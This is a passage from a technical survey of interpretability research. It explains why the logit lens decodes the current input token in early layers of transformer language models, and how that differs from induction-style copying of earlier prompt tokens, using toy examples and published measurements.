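The input and output arrangements are still related. Lopardo and colleagues found that the rotation that best aligns the input rows with the output rows raised their average cosine to 0.44 in OLMo and 0.46 in Pythia. An unrestricted linear map raised it to 0.57 and 0.52. If the first few blocks of an untied model partly applied such a map, the current token could appear in the readouts after layer 0 even if it was absent at the start.

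Gu, Aleti and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Weight Tying*, argue that even tying does not make the input and output sides consistent. They want decoding to invert encoding exactly, so that multiplying the embedding matrix by the output matrix gives the identity. In their method, each token v has a vector z_v. The embedding transforms it by the inverse of a learned matrix T, and the output side transforms it by T itself. At layer 0 the two cancel, so the score of token u for input v is z_u · z_v. Exact inversion in this sense does not guarantee that a token decodes to itself. As with ordinary tying, v decodes to itself only if |z_v|² exceeds z_u · z_v for every other u.

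Gu and colleagues also report that the input and output embeddings of ordinarily tied models diverge, with cosine distances of 0.008 to 0.017 in the Granite and Qwen3 models they trained further. These figures are hard to reconcile with tying, because tied models use the same matrix for input and output.

### How the output side shapes a shared matrix

A shared matrix has to provide useful inputs for the first block and separate the possible next tokens at the end. Lopardo and colleagues investigated which role dominates by comparing tied models with similar untied ones. OLMo-1B offers the closest comparison because its developers released tied and untied versions with the same core architecture, though trained on different versions of the dataset.

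Separate training runs orient their vectors arbitrarily, so the researchers first fitted a linear map between each pair of matrices. After alignment, the tied OLMo matrix had an average cosine of 0.72 with the untied output matrix and 0.53 with the untied input matrix. The corresponding cosines for GPT-Neo-2.7B and Pythia-2.8B were 0.64 and 0.51. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B have vectors with different numbers of dimensions, so the researchers compared each token's ten nearest neighbours instead. The tied matrix shared 71% of these neighbours with the untied output matrix and 37% with the untied input matrix.

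Press and Wolf had found the same tendency in recurrent networks and explained it by how often training updates each row. A training step updates only the current token's row through its role as an input, but it updates every row through its role as an output, because the model scores every token. A shared row therefore gets most of its updates from its role as an output.

Lopardo and colleagues measured this imbalance while training a tied OLMo-1B from scratch. Over the first 1,000 steps, the output side supplied about 70% of the gradient, which determines how training changes the matrix. To test whether the imbalance causes the resemblance, they multiplied the input side's contribution by five in another run. After 10,000 steps, similarity to the untied input matrix had risen from 0.216 to 0.222, and similarity to the untied output matrix had fallen from 0.384 to 0.369. Both changes were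 in the predicted direction, but they were small and based on one run per setting. The model did not become consistently better at other tasks.

The output role's dominance in shaping the shared matrix does not weaken the echo at layer 0, because the condition |e_v|² > e_u · e_v depends only on the embeddings' lengths and the angles between them. Tying may even make the tokens easier to tell apart. In small OLMo models, *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) found that the rows of a tied matrix were less similar to one another than those of a separate output matrix.

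### A perfect echo and a poor next-token guess

Lopardo and colleagues trained a tuned lens for the tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B and measured the KL divergence between its readouts and each model's final output. At the input layer, the divergence was about 9.2 bits for the tied model and 7.0 for the untied one. This seems to contradict the echo of the input token, because if tying makes the embedding easy to decode, one might expect the tied model to have the lower divergence.

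An echo is a match with the token just read, whereas the 9.2 bits measure how badly a learned map predicts the model's final distribution over the next token. If a layer-0 lens returns "New" with certainty after the model reads "New", it echoes the input perfectly but fails to predict "York" as the next token.

In the toy vocabulary, a learned map could rotate every state by 90 degrees anticlockwise. This would turn "cat" from (2, 0), which decodes to "cat" without the map, into (0, 2), which decodes to "sat", a good guess at the next token. But the same rotation would turn "sat" from (0, 2) into (−2, 0), where the best-scoring token is "sat" again, a poor guess. The tuned lens has only one map per layer for the whole vocabulary, so its success depends on how the embeddings are arranged. The state at layer 0 identifies the current token in both versions of OLMo, but the untied version's arrangement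 apparently makes it easier for such a map to turn tokens into likely next tokens.

The tied models also had higher divergence in the two other comparisons, with about 17 bits for GPT-Neo-2.7B against 7 for Pythia-2.8B, and 25 for Qwen3-4B against 12 for Qwen3-8B. The two high values are suspicious because the learned maps did worse than a uniform distribution over the vocabulary, which would diverge from the final output by at most 15.6 bits for GPT-Neo, as for GPT-2, and about 17 bits for Qwen3. This suggests that the maps' training had not converged. The OLMo values do not have this problem.

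Lopardo and colleagues interpret the higher divergence as a drawback of tying, because the first block has to work with embeddings shaped for the output. They caution that later layers may compensate for it.

Weight tying makes it easy for the logit lens to return the input token at layer 0, but it cannot explain why this lasts for many more layers in some models than in others. GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, BLOOM and OPT-125M all use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. Yet *interpreting GPT* found that the input token had almost disappeared from GPT-2's decodings after one block, while it stays the top token for many more layers in the other three models.

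## How the layers' additions displace the embedding

The logit lens stops returning the current token once the blocks' additions favour some other token by more than the embedding favours the current one. In models with tied weights, when this happens depends on the lengths of the embedding and the additions, and on the additions' direction. Researchers have measured lengths and directions in several models, but rarely in relation to the current token, so much of the explanation for why GPT-2 differs from Gemma-2-2B is still conjecture.

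### The condition for an echo to persist

Let S_ℓ be everything the model has added to the current token's embedding e_v by layer ℓ, including GPT-2's position vector. The hidden state is then

h_ℓ = e_v + S_ℓ

A dot product with a sum is the sum of the dot products, so every score splits into separate contributions. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, use this to write a token's final score as one term from the embedding plus one term from each attention layer and MLP. The same works at an intermediate layer. With tied weights and no learned gains, token u scores e_u · e_v + e_u · S_ℓ, and the current token v scores e_v · e_v + e_v · S_ℓ. The current token therefore stays ahead of u as long as

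(e_v − e_u) · e_v > (e_u − e_v) · S_ℓ

The left side is v's lead over u at layer 0, which is the same at every depth. The right side is the amount by which the additions raise u relative to v. The echo ends at the first layer where the right side is larger for at least one token u. As at layer 0, RMSNorm without gains doesn't affect the comparison.

Without the longer vector for "the", the example vocabulary is cat = (2, 0), sat = (0, 2) and mat = (1, 1). When the model reads "cat", the embedding alone gives that token a logit 4 higher than that of "sat" and 2 higher than that of "mat".

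| Sum of additions | State | Score of "cat" | Score of "sat" | Score of "mat" | Readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (2, 0) | 4 | 0 | 2 | cat |
| (0, 1) | (2, 1) | 4 | 2 | 3 | cat |
| (−0.5, 2.5) | (1.5, 2.5) | 3 | 5 | 4 | sat |
| (2.5, 0.5) | (4.5, 0.5) | 9 | 1 | 5 | cat |
| (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | 2 | 0 | 1 | cat |

The addition (0, 1) points in the same direction as the vector for "sat" but is too short to change the readout from "cat". The additions (−0.5, 2.5) and (2.5, 0.5) have the same length, but the first changes the readout to "sat" and the second strengthens "cat".

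If e_v and e_u have the same length, the shortest addition that can make u's logit equal v's is half the distance between the two vectors. For "cat" and "sat" this is about 1.41, and an addition that doesn't point straight from one vector to the other must be longer. When two tokens have similar vectors, as a word and its plural do, a much shorter addition is enough. This may be why Gemma-2-2B returned "chords" at the position of "chord" just after it had stopped returning "chord".

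To displace the current token, an addition in a random direction must be much longer than one pointing along another token's embedding. If the embeddings all had the same length and were like the random vectors in the estimate for Pythia-2.8B, where the best match has a cosine of about 0.08, a random addition would have to be about 12 times as long as the current token's embedding before another token overtook it. An addition along another token's embedding would only have to be slightly longer than the current token's embedding. Real embeddings share common components, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they suggest that direction can matter more than length.

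### How long the additions are

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured the length of each block's output relative to the residual stream it is added to. Their main results come from Llama 3.1 70B on ten school-level maths problems. The ratio stays fairly steady through the first half of the network, drops sharply near the middle and rises again in the last few layers. In Qwen 3 32B, unlike the other models they examined, the early layers contribute less than the late ones.

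A falling ratio is what one would expect if the stream grows and the blocks' outputs don't keep up. In *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026), the researchers explain the growth by the additive design. If a block adds a vector u to a state h, the squared length of the result is

|h + u|² = |h|² + 2 h · u + |u|²

The stream becomes longer whenever u is perpendicular to h or points partly the same way. The longer the stream is, the less a vector of a given length can turn it. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 10 turns a state of length 10 by 45 degrees but a state of length 100 by only about 6 degrees. Later blocks could compensate with larger outputs, but weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, discourages this.

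According to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), the length of the stream grows exponentially with depth in several models. In the largest GPT-2, it grows by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, or nearly fivefold in total. The growth is faster in the first few layers.

The persistence condition compares the blocks' additions with a fixed head start, so a longer stream does not by itself make an echo harder for later blocks to end. Suppose ten blocks write long vectors that favour neither "cat" nor "sat". The state becomes much longer and harder to turn, but an eleventh block still needs to favour "sat" by the same 4 points. If blocks' outputs grow along with the stream, later blocks can overcome the head start more easily than early ones.

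An echo can also persist while the state grows much longer. If perpendicular additions make a state five times as long as the embedding, its cosine with the embedding falls to 0.2, which is still well above the 0.08 of the best random match. An echo could therefore last for half of BLOOM's or OPT-125M's depth despite a large growth in length, provided the additions don't point strongly towards other tokens.

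The embedding's length varies between tokens. Lopardo and colleagues plotted it against token frequency for OLMo-1B after 10,000 training steps. In the untied version, nearly all input embeddings had lengths between 0.8 and 1.0, close to their starting values. In the tied version, lengths rose with frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences in a sample of English text, then declined for the most common tokens. *Copy Suppression* (2023) reports that function words such as "of" and "the" also tend to have shorter vectors than the average token in GPT-2 Small.

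A longer embedding usually gives the input token a larger initial lead over other tokens, because |e_v|² grows with the square of the embedding's length while e_u · e_v grows only in proportion to it. The lens should therefore return moderately common words for more layers than function words. The seven positions from Gemma-2-2B fit this prediction only loosely. "Musical" lasts by far the longest and "of" and "into" disappear early, but "the" lasts for more layers than "chord".

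### Which way the additions point

Csordás and colleagues also computed the cosine between each block's output and the residual stream. They interpret a negative cosine as erasing existing content, a positive one as strengthening it, and one near zero as writing something new. In Llama 3.1 70B, the cosine is close to zero at the first layer, mostly positive for the next few, and mostly negative for the rest of the first half, then turns positive around the middle. Logit-lens readouts begin to approach the model's final prediction at about the same depth.

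The cosine measurement cannot establish that the first half of the network removes the current token and the second half builds up the next one. The stream at layer 20 contains the embedding and the outputs of 20 blocks, and a negative cosine doesn't show which of these the block is removing. Csordás and colleagues add that a block can erase one feature and write another in the same step, in which case the new feature would not show up in the cosine. Llama 3.1 70B also has separate input and output matrices, so its layer-0 state is unlikely to decode to the current token.

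The dot product of each block's output with the current token's row of W_U would show which blocks stop the logit lens from returning that token. Ferrando and colleagues make the same kind of calculation for pairs of candidate next words, such as "has" and "have", to find which earlier words led the model to prefer one of them. Their models include OPT-125M and the 560-million-parameter BLOOM, in which the logit lens returns the current token through many layers.

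Most additions have only a weak direct connection to the next-token prediction. In Pythia 6.9B, Belrose and colleagues compared each layer's output with the direction in which a small change would increase the prediction error fastest. The cosine was negative at least 95% of the time at every layer, so the layers consistently reduce the error, but its magnitude never exceeded 0.05. The prediction can therefore improve steadily while most of what the layers add serves some other purpose. Early layers may contribute to the prediction even when the logit lens returns the input token.

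### Scaling and normalising the embedding

Some models change the length of the embedding before the first block. Gemma models multiply it by the square root of its number of dimensions, which is 48 for the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B. The output side uses the same matrix without this factor. The first block's attention layer normalises its input, so multiplying the embedding by a constant c leaves the attention output the same. The MLP's output can change, because the MLP reads the sum of the scaled embedding and the attention output. The stream now holds c times the embedding, and if S_1 is what the first block adds to it, the persistence condition becomes

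c · (e_v − e_u) · e_v > (e_u − e_v) · S_1

The factor c multiplies the input token's head start. In the toy vocabulary, the addition (−0.5, 2.5) changes the decoding from "cat" to "sat" when c = 1. With c = 2 and the same addition, the state is (3.5, 2.5), and the lens still returns "cat", which scores 7 against 5 for "sat".

BLOOM normalises the embedding right after lookup, so the vector's length depends mainly on learned gains instead of on the token's row in the embedding matrix. This could make the embedding longer or shorter relative to the first block's output, so its effect on whether the logit lens returns the input token is hard to predict without measuring both lengths.

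Gemma's scaling is a plausible reason why it returns the current token through so many layers, and BLOOM's normalisation may contribute to the same behaviour in BLOOM. However, training could offset either feature, for instance by making the embeddings shorter or the blocks' outputs larger. A proper test would train two models that differ only in that feature and compare how many layers return the current token, but no such comparison appears to exist. Neither feature is necessary for this behaviour, because OPT-125M has neither and still returns the current token in more than half its layers.

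### Why the first block matters most

Unlike all later layers, the first receives only the embedding and, in some models, a position vector. Belrose and colleagues tested how much each layer matters by deleting the 32 layers of Pythia 6.9B one at a time and passing the state on unchanged. Deleting the first layer severely damaged the model's predictions, while deleting any other layer had an almost imperceptible effect. Earlier work had found the same pattern in residual networks for image recognition.

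This experiment shows that later layers depend on the first block's output, but not that the first block stops the logit lens from returning the input token. The first block might be essential because it brings in context from neighbouring words, re-encodes the current word, or both. The result also doesn't show that the other 31 layers are useless. The test removed only one layer at a time, and neighbouring layers may do similar work, so each can make up for the loss of another.

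In GPT-2 Small, the first block's MLP appears to take over the embedding's role. *Copy Suppression* cites earlier studies in which later parts of the network that needed the input token's identity relied more on this MLP's output than on the embedding. The researchers call this output the "effective embedding" and compute it with attention switched off, so that it depends on only one token.

A further experiment tested whether GPT-2 Small still needs the original embedding once the first MLP has added its output to the stream. Subtracting the embedding at that point changed the average prediction loss on 3,000 long documents from 3.047 to 3.044, a very slight improvement. After block 1, the model can therefore do without the vector responsible for the layer-0 echo.

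This fits the finding in *interpreting GPT* that the current token almost disappears from the readouts after one block. If the model no longer needs the embedding, larger additions can displace it without hurting predictions. But *interpreting GPT* examined the largest version, and the subtraction experiment measured prediction loss instead of logit-lens readouts. It is still unclear whether the current token loses first place because the first block's output is much longer than the embedding, because that output points towards other tokens, or for both reasons.

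Re-encoding the input can help GPT-2 because its embedding and unembedding weights are tied. *Copy Suppression* cites Elhage and colleagues' result that a model with tied embeddings and no blocks cannot capture word pairs perfectly, because it gives both orders of a pair the same score. An early MLP can break this symmetry by replacing the shared vector with one better suited as an input. However, the models that keep decoding to the input token for many layers also have tied weights, so something else must determine how soon the original embedding loses its influence on the readout.

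Csordás and colleagues interpret the near-zero cosine of the first layer in Llama 3.1 70B as a sign that the layer mainly collects context from neighbouring tokens. Re-encoding the current token in a new direction would also give a cosine near zero, so the measurement is compatible with the kind of change found in GPT-2 Small.

### Components that subtract the current token

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* reports the hypothesis that some components perform "memory management" by removing information from the residual stream. A block could in principle remove the current token by adding −e_v, the negative of the token's embedding.

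Removing part of the embedding changes the readout only if the vector also contains something else. In the table above, adding (−1, 0) to the vector for "cat" halves it to (1, 0), which still decodes to "cat". The final normalisation restores its original length, so the probabilities don't change. Subtraction helps to end an echo only when other additions have already raised another token's score. The addition (−0.5, 2.5) subtracts from "cat" and adds to "sat", but (0, 2.5) alone would also have put "sat" first, by 5 to 4.

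A block cannot easily remove the embedding exactly because it receives a normalised copy of the state. A short embedding in a short state can give the block the same input as a long embedding in a long state, but removing them requires vectors of different lengths. Writing new information with larger vectors avoids this problem, which is one possible reason the residual stream's norm grows with depth.

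The clearest known example of a component that subtracts tokens is an attention head in block 11 of 12 in GPT-2 Small. An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel, each with its own rule for which positions to read from. *Copy Suppression* shows that this head lowers the scores of tokens that already occur in the text and that the model is about to predict. In 78% of cases where the head put more than 10% of its attention on a token, that token was among the ten whose scores it reduced most.

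The researchers offer three theories for why such heads form. The heads may make the model less overconfident, they may correct earlier heads that copy words too readily, or they may counteract the direct path from embedding to output in tied models, which would otherwise make the model predict the current token again. If the third theory is right, these heads directly counter the self-echo.

The evidence for this theory is mixed. The strongest such heads the researchers found are in GPT-2 Small and similar models from Stanford, all of which have tied weights. The head also tends not to act on function words, which need less correction because their vectors are short. But the other two theories explain this as well, and similar heads occur in models without tied weights. The researchers suggest examining training checkpoints to see whether these heads start out attending to their own position.

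A head in block 11 acts too late to explain why an echo ends after block 1. If such heads help remove the current token in any model, they are more likely to matter in models where the token persists into the later layers.

### Training with a weakened residual path

Lys and colleagues tested whether models predict better if the current token has less influence on later layers. They trained GPT-2-style models with 150 million parameters and 12 layers on 10 billion tokens of educational web text. In selected layers they multiplied the incoming state by a factor α before adding the block's output:

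h_ℓ = α · h_(ℓ−1) + u_ℓ

An ordinary transformer has α = 1. Setting α to 0 discards the incoming state, but this made training worse, so the experiments used values above 0 to weaken the state without removing it.

Weakening the path at the first layer gives α · e + u_1, which shrinks only the embedding. Weakening it at the last layer shrinks the embedding and the outputs of the first 11 blocks by the same factor, leaving only block 12's output at full strength. A benefit at the first layer would therefore be better evidence than a benefit at the last layer that the embedding was interfering.

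Lys and colleagues first trained 12 models, weakening a different fixed layer in each. They also trained a model with a learned gate that could distribute the weakening over the layers. The gate initially spread the weakening evenly but soon concentrated it on the last layer.

| Test data | Score of the ordinary model | Change with one fixed layer weakened | Change with the learned gate |
|---|---|---|---|
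| Wikitext | 28.46 | +0.16 | +0.29 |
| LAMBADA | 32.99 | +0.39 | +0.53 |
| OpenWebText | 34.74 | +0.10 | +0.76 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 38.87 | +0.11 | +0.32 |

Higher scores are better, so all eight changes are in the hoped-for direction. But they are small, and the paper doesn't report how much scores vary by chance across repeated training runs.

The paper is inconsistent about where changes to a layer help. In the section on single-layer experiments, it reports that weakening only the first layer consistently improved the validation loss, and that the last layer was the second-best choice. The later discussion and conclusion state that fixed changes help late in the network, and neither mentions the first layer. Both could be true if changes help at both ends of the network but not in the middle. The difference matters for the explanation because only a change at the first layer singles out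 the embedding.

Lys and colleagues state that the learned gate reduced the mismatch between input and output representations, but they give no figures for this in the trained models, so the improvement might have another cause, such as easier training. The late transition in Gemma-2-2B motivated the experiment, but the test used a GPT-2-style design, and in GPT-2 itself the current token hardly survives the first block. Repeating the experiment with a model whose decodings return the current token for many layers would be more informative.

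### What remains of the token after the echo ends

The hidden state may still contain full information about a token after the lens stops returning it, because the lens measures the state along only one direction per token, the token's row in W_U. Researchers often look for information in other directions by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property from the hidden state.

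Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, trained probes to identify the current token at each layer of Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and several models built to compare texts. Each probe applies a learned linear map to the state, adds a constant vector and finds the most similar row of the input embedding matrix. It can therefore recognise a token even after the layers have changed the direction of its vector, as long as the same map works for the whole vocabulary.

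The probes identified the current token with high accuracy in the earliest layers. Accuracy was lowest around the middle of the network, partly recovered in later layers and fell again near the end. The recovery suggests that the token's identity had not disappeared in the middle. Earlier positions cannot supply it, because their states do not depend on the token. Apart from what can easily be guessed from the context, the information must have stayed in the state at that position in a form that a linear probe could not read well.

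Some tokens become hard to decode much sooner than others. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, trained probes on Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b to identify the current token and its neighbours. At the last token of multi-token names and words, the probes' accuracy dropped sharply within the early layers. At the end of "Star Wars", for example, the probes soon fail to recover either "Wars" or the preceding "Star" from the hidden state. This drop doesn't occur at other tokens, including "Star" at its own position.

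Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model replaces the separate tokens with a representation of the whole name or word. This makes sense for a word like "northeastern", which Llama-2-7b splits into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", because "astern" is of little use by itself. They found the pattern in thousands of prompts about known entities and in more than 80,000 multi-token words from Wikipedia.

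The reverse inference, from a strong drop to a multi-token word or name, is less reliable. When the researchers searched Wikipedia text for sequences with a strong drop, only 45% of those found in Llama-2-7b and 5% of those found in Llama-3-8b were multi-token words or names. Some of the others were common phrases or pieces of code, which a model may also treat as units.

Low probe accuracy still doesn't show that the information is gone. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that if a transformer starts from random weights and trains for a finite number of steps under standard conditions, the probability that any two different prompts produce exactly the same hidden state at their last position is zero.

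The proof relies on the smoothness of the network as a function of its weights. For any two prompts, the distance between their states is either zero for all weights or zero only for a vanishingly small set of them. It cannot be zero for all weights, because one can construct a network that keeps the two prompts apart. Random starting weights have no chance of falling in the exceptional set, and the researchers show that training doesn't move them into it. Collisions are possible in deliberately built models, for example if two tokens have identical embeddings.

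Nikolaou and colleagues tested whether distinct states are far enough apart to tell apart in practice. They compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts in six models and found no collisions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two states was 0.001 after the first layer, 0.129 in the middle and 0.620 at the end, all far above their collision threshold of 0.000001.

An algorithm called SIPIT recovers the input text from the model's weights and the hidden states at every position of one layer. Starting with the first position, it runs the model on candidate tokens and keeps the one that reproduces the observed state. It then adds that token to the recovered text and repeats the search at the next position. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, SIPIT recovered every token from GPT-2 Small, in 28 seconds per prompt on average. A version that tried candidates in random order took more than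 an hour.

*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) confirms that GPT-2 meets the conditions of the proof, so the remaining difficulty is recovering the input efficiently. In GPT-2 models, the logit lens stops returning the current input token after about one block, but the hidden states still contain enough information to reconstruct the whole input exactly.

A small example shows how SIPIT can succeed where a linear probe fails. Suppose a state has two coordinates and depends on the current word, A or B, and the previous word, X or Y.

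| Previous word | State if the current word is A | State if the current word is B |
|---|---|---|
| X | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Y | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |

All four states are different, so each identifies its two words exactly. But no straight line separates the two states for A from the two for B, so a linear probe cannot classify all four correctly. SIPIT has already recovered the previous word when it reaches this position, so it only has to distinguish two states in one row of the table.

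The model may not use all the information that an algorithm can recover. In Llama 3.1 8B, Csordás and colleagues replaced the state at a single position with an average state and measured how much the answer to an arithmetic question changed. Replacing the state at any token of the question affected the answer until about the middle of the network, and had little effect after that. Later positions therefore seem to use a token's state through roughly the first half of the layers. But the replacement removes everything in the state, so it doesn't show how much of this effect depends on the token's identity.

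## How the echo differs from copying other tokens of the prompt

A word from the prompt can appear in a logit-lens readout in two ways. In a self-echo, the word is the current token, whose embedding has been in the residual stream at that position since layer 0. In prompt copying, an attention head reads a token at an earlier position and writes it into the stream at the current one. For example, at the final token of "Water boils at sea level. Water", the readout "Water" may be an echo. The readout "boils" cannot be an echo, but it could be a copy or an ordinary next-word prediction.

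### The two terms in a token's score

Let w_u be the row of W_U for token u. Leaving out normalisation before the readout, the score of u at position i after ℓ blocks is

score_i(u) = w_u · e_i + Σ a_ij (w_u · M h_j) + MLP terms

The first term comes from the current token's embedding e_i and produces the echo without any attention. The sum runs over every attention head in the first ℓ blocks and every position j up to i. For each head, a_ij is the share of position i's attention that goes to position j, h_j is the normalised state at position j just before the head's block, and M is the matrix that maps that state to the head's output. Copying from earlier in the prompt comes from the terms with j < i.

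At layer 0 the sum is empty, so a readout there cannot be a copy of another token. The first token of a text has no earlier positions to read from, so nothing can be copied to it at any layer.

A head can also attend to its own position (j = i). If it writes a vector similar to the one it reads, it strengthens the echo. In the example vocabulary, cat = (2, 0), sat = (0, 2) and mat = (1, 1), and each token has the same vector for input and output. The text is "sat cat", and a single head in block 1 triples whatever it reads. The table shows the result at the position of "cat", without normalisation or an MLP.

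| Attention from "cat" | State | Score of "cat" | Score of "sat" | Score of "mat" | Readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No head | (2, 0) | 4 | 0 | 2 | cat |
| 75% to "sat", 25% to "cat" | (3.5, 4.5) | 7 | 9 | 8 | sat |
| 25% to "sat", 75% to "cat" | (6.5, 1.5) | 13 | 3 | 8 | cat |

In the last row, the lead of "cat" over "sat" grows from 4 to 10. Of the 13 points for "cat", 4 come from the embedding and 9 come from the head attending to the current position. Attention may therefore strengthen an echo that lasts for many layers, even though an echo can occur without it.

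### How an induction head copies a token

The best-understood copying mechanism is the induction head, which continues a pattern that occurred earlier in the text. After "A B … A", it raises the score of B. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe a circuit of two attention heads in different layers:

1. At the position of B, a "previous-token head" attends one position back, to A, and adds a vector that identifies A. The state at B now encodes both B itself and the fact that A came before it.
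2. At the second A, the induction head, in a later layer, computes a query from the current token and compares it with a key from each earlier position. The key at B matches, because it encodes the preceding A.
3. The induction head attends to B and adds a vector that raises B's score.
4. The logit lens at the second A returns B if this addition outweighs A's lead and B also beats every other token.

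*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that the circuit needs two layers because the states at B and at the second A initially share no information. An induction head's copy can therefore appear at layer 2 at the earliest. A simpler head that attends to any plausible earlier word could add a copy to the stream at layer 1.

Step 2 depends on the identity of the current token, which is also the token the logit lens returns in an echo. The induction head can read that identity from directions in the state other than the one that makes the lens return the token, so induction can still work at layers where the echo has ended.

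Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, to separate induction from general knowledge of which words go together. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) uses a similar test with 16 sequences of 128 random tokens, each repeated once. It counts a head as an induction head if, during the repeat, the head gives on average more than 0.3 of its attention to the token that followed the current token's first occurrence. For a previous-token head, the threshold is 0.5 on the preceding position. The test also measures each head's attention to the current position, which would help find heads that could strengthen an echo. A high score is only a first step in identifying them, because attention patterns don't show what a head writes to the residual stream.

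How strongly induction heads attend to an earlier token also depends on whether a repeat is due. *France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026) examined phrases that list an item twice, like the one in its title. Induction heads in Llama-2-7b attended strongly to the earlier item when the model was about to repeat it, but not in a control prompt.

### When copied tokens appear in the readouts

Using GPT-2, nostalgebraist tested a text that says "when people say plasma, they mean a state of matter" and then continues with "Other times, when people say". The model correctly predicts "plasma" after the second "say", but in the logit lens "plasma" ranks far down the list until the very last layers. This surprised nostalgebraist, because the phrase "when people say" repeats word for word and a simple rule for continuing repetitions would have been enough.

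The first "plasma" keeps a high rank at its own position. In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist suggested that this might be how the model keeps rare tokens available for later copying. This is plausible but unproven, since an attention head could also read the word from a direction that the lens does not show. The copy appears late, which may mean that a head copied "plasma" only near the end, or that it did so earlier in a form that the lens could not decode.

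In another example from *interpreting GPT*, the text kept repeating itself. Even after several rounds, the repetition appeared in the readouts only in the upper half of the network.

Larger comparisons also find that copied answers appear late in the lens. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026, *Memory vs. Context?*) gave 31 models prompts that stated something false, for example that the capital of Poland is London, and then asked about the same fact. At the last position of the prompt, they compared the logit-lens log-probabilities of the false answer in the prompt and the correct one from training. The two answers separated decisively only in the second half of the network, in all four model families (Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral-3). The last token of these prompts is a colon, so neither answer could be a self-echo.

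Finding out when copying happens, and not just when a lens shows it, requires intervening in the model. He, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, using Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers. Their prompts state a person's name and then ask for it. In one experiment, they let the position that produces the answer read the name only within a window of 8, 10 or 12 consecutive layers. The model never gave the name when the window was in the first half of the network. Windows in the second half often worked, and the best of the longer ones came close to full recovery.

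In the opposite experiment, the researchers blocked attention to the name in one eight-layer window at a time. Blocking it in the first half of the network caused few or no failures. Blocking it just past the middle or at the end did the most damage, while blocking it around layer 24 did little for most prompts. So in this model, the copying itself happens late. The result covers only one model and one simple task, but it fits the lens readouts from other models.

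Early layers still contribute indirectly. He and colleagues prevented the other words of the prompt from attending to the name, which caused many errors. For the two prompt types with the most failures, restoring that attention in layers 5 and 6 alone repaired much of the damage. In these two prompt types, the other words' attention to the name made later layers attend to it more strongly. The other words mostly did not store the name themselves.

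Some tokens from the prompt appear early. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* gave models multiple-choice questions with four worked examples and tracked the answer letters with the tuned lens. The valid options reached the top ranks within the first half of the network, and the choice between them came later. The letters occur in the prompt, so copying may have helped, but the experiment does not trace where they came from. The tuned lens can also show a prediction at layers where the logit lens does not.

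The depth at which a token appears helps distinguish an echo from a copy. If the current token appears at layer 0 and stays on top for several layers, an echo is the natural explanation. If a different token from the prompt first appears in the second half of the layers, copying is more likely. Depth alone is not conclusive, because an attention head can reinforce the current token late and a copy can in principle appear early.

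### Words from a list at a comma

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes an experiment in which words from a list appear in lens readouts at the commas between them. These words can't be echoes, because the input token at those positions is a comma. The researchers gave the model lists of 80 comma-separated words and applied the Jacobian lens at each comma. They counted a list word as present if it ranked among the top 25 tokens at any layer in a middle band, from roughly layer 38 to layer 92.

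When the words were unrelated, about six of the words read so far were present at any given comma. This number stayed flat as the list grew, and all but the most recent few words dropped out. Only one or two were present at a single layer.

The current token at each of these positions is the comma, so an echo would return a comma. The comma's embedding contains no information about which words came before it, so any information about particular list words must have come through attention. The counting rule also matters, because finding six words in the top 25 across dozens of layers is a much weaker result than finding six words that each rank first at least once.

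With lists of related words, by contrast, nearly the whole family of 80 words appeared in the readout within the first few items, including words the model had not yet read. After the single word "shark", the readout already contained "whale", "fish" and "ocean". The model cannot attend to later tokens, so the unread words cannot be copies. The researchers conclude that the model represents the shared category, which brings up many of its members at once.

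A decoded token that matches a word in the prompt is weak evidence of copying when the word is easy to guess from the topic. In a list of animals, "whale" might appear at a comma because "whale" came earlier in the list or because "shark" did. A list of unrelated words provides better evidence because the other items do little to predict the matching word.

The researchers then switched categories within a list. After eight animals, a single colour word filled the readout with colours and removed most of the animals. In lists made of four blocks of 20 words, each category stayed in the readout throughout its block and disappeared within a few words of the next one. These words persist across many positions, whereas a self-echo changes at every position with the current token.

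Another experiment supports the role of attention. Using the model's weights, the researchers identified the 1% of middle-layer heads that seemed best suited to passing Jacobian-lens content from one position to another. They switched these heads off and checked how many of the lens's original top 25 tokens remained. At the most affected layers, 67% remained, compared with 86% after switching off the same number of random heads. The model's top prediction for the next token changed at only 5% of positions, against 2% for the random heads. The heads therefore affect the lens's output much more than the model's next-token predictions. Because the experiment used ordinary documents, it does not show that the same heads carry the words in the lists.

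### Copying a word and copying its meaning

Copying doesn't always reproduce the original token. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes token induction heads, which copy text token by token, from concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of a whole word.

They found the two kinds of head by comparing two prompts. The first contained a sequence of random tokens followed by a word of several tokens, and then repeated the random sequence. In the second, random tokens replaced everything before the repeat. They inserted each head's output from the first prompt into the second and measured which tokens became more likely. If a head raised the probability of the word's second token before the model had produced the first, it was probably carrying the whole word. To find token heads, they used random tokens and measured the probability of the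 next one.

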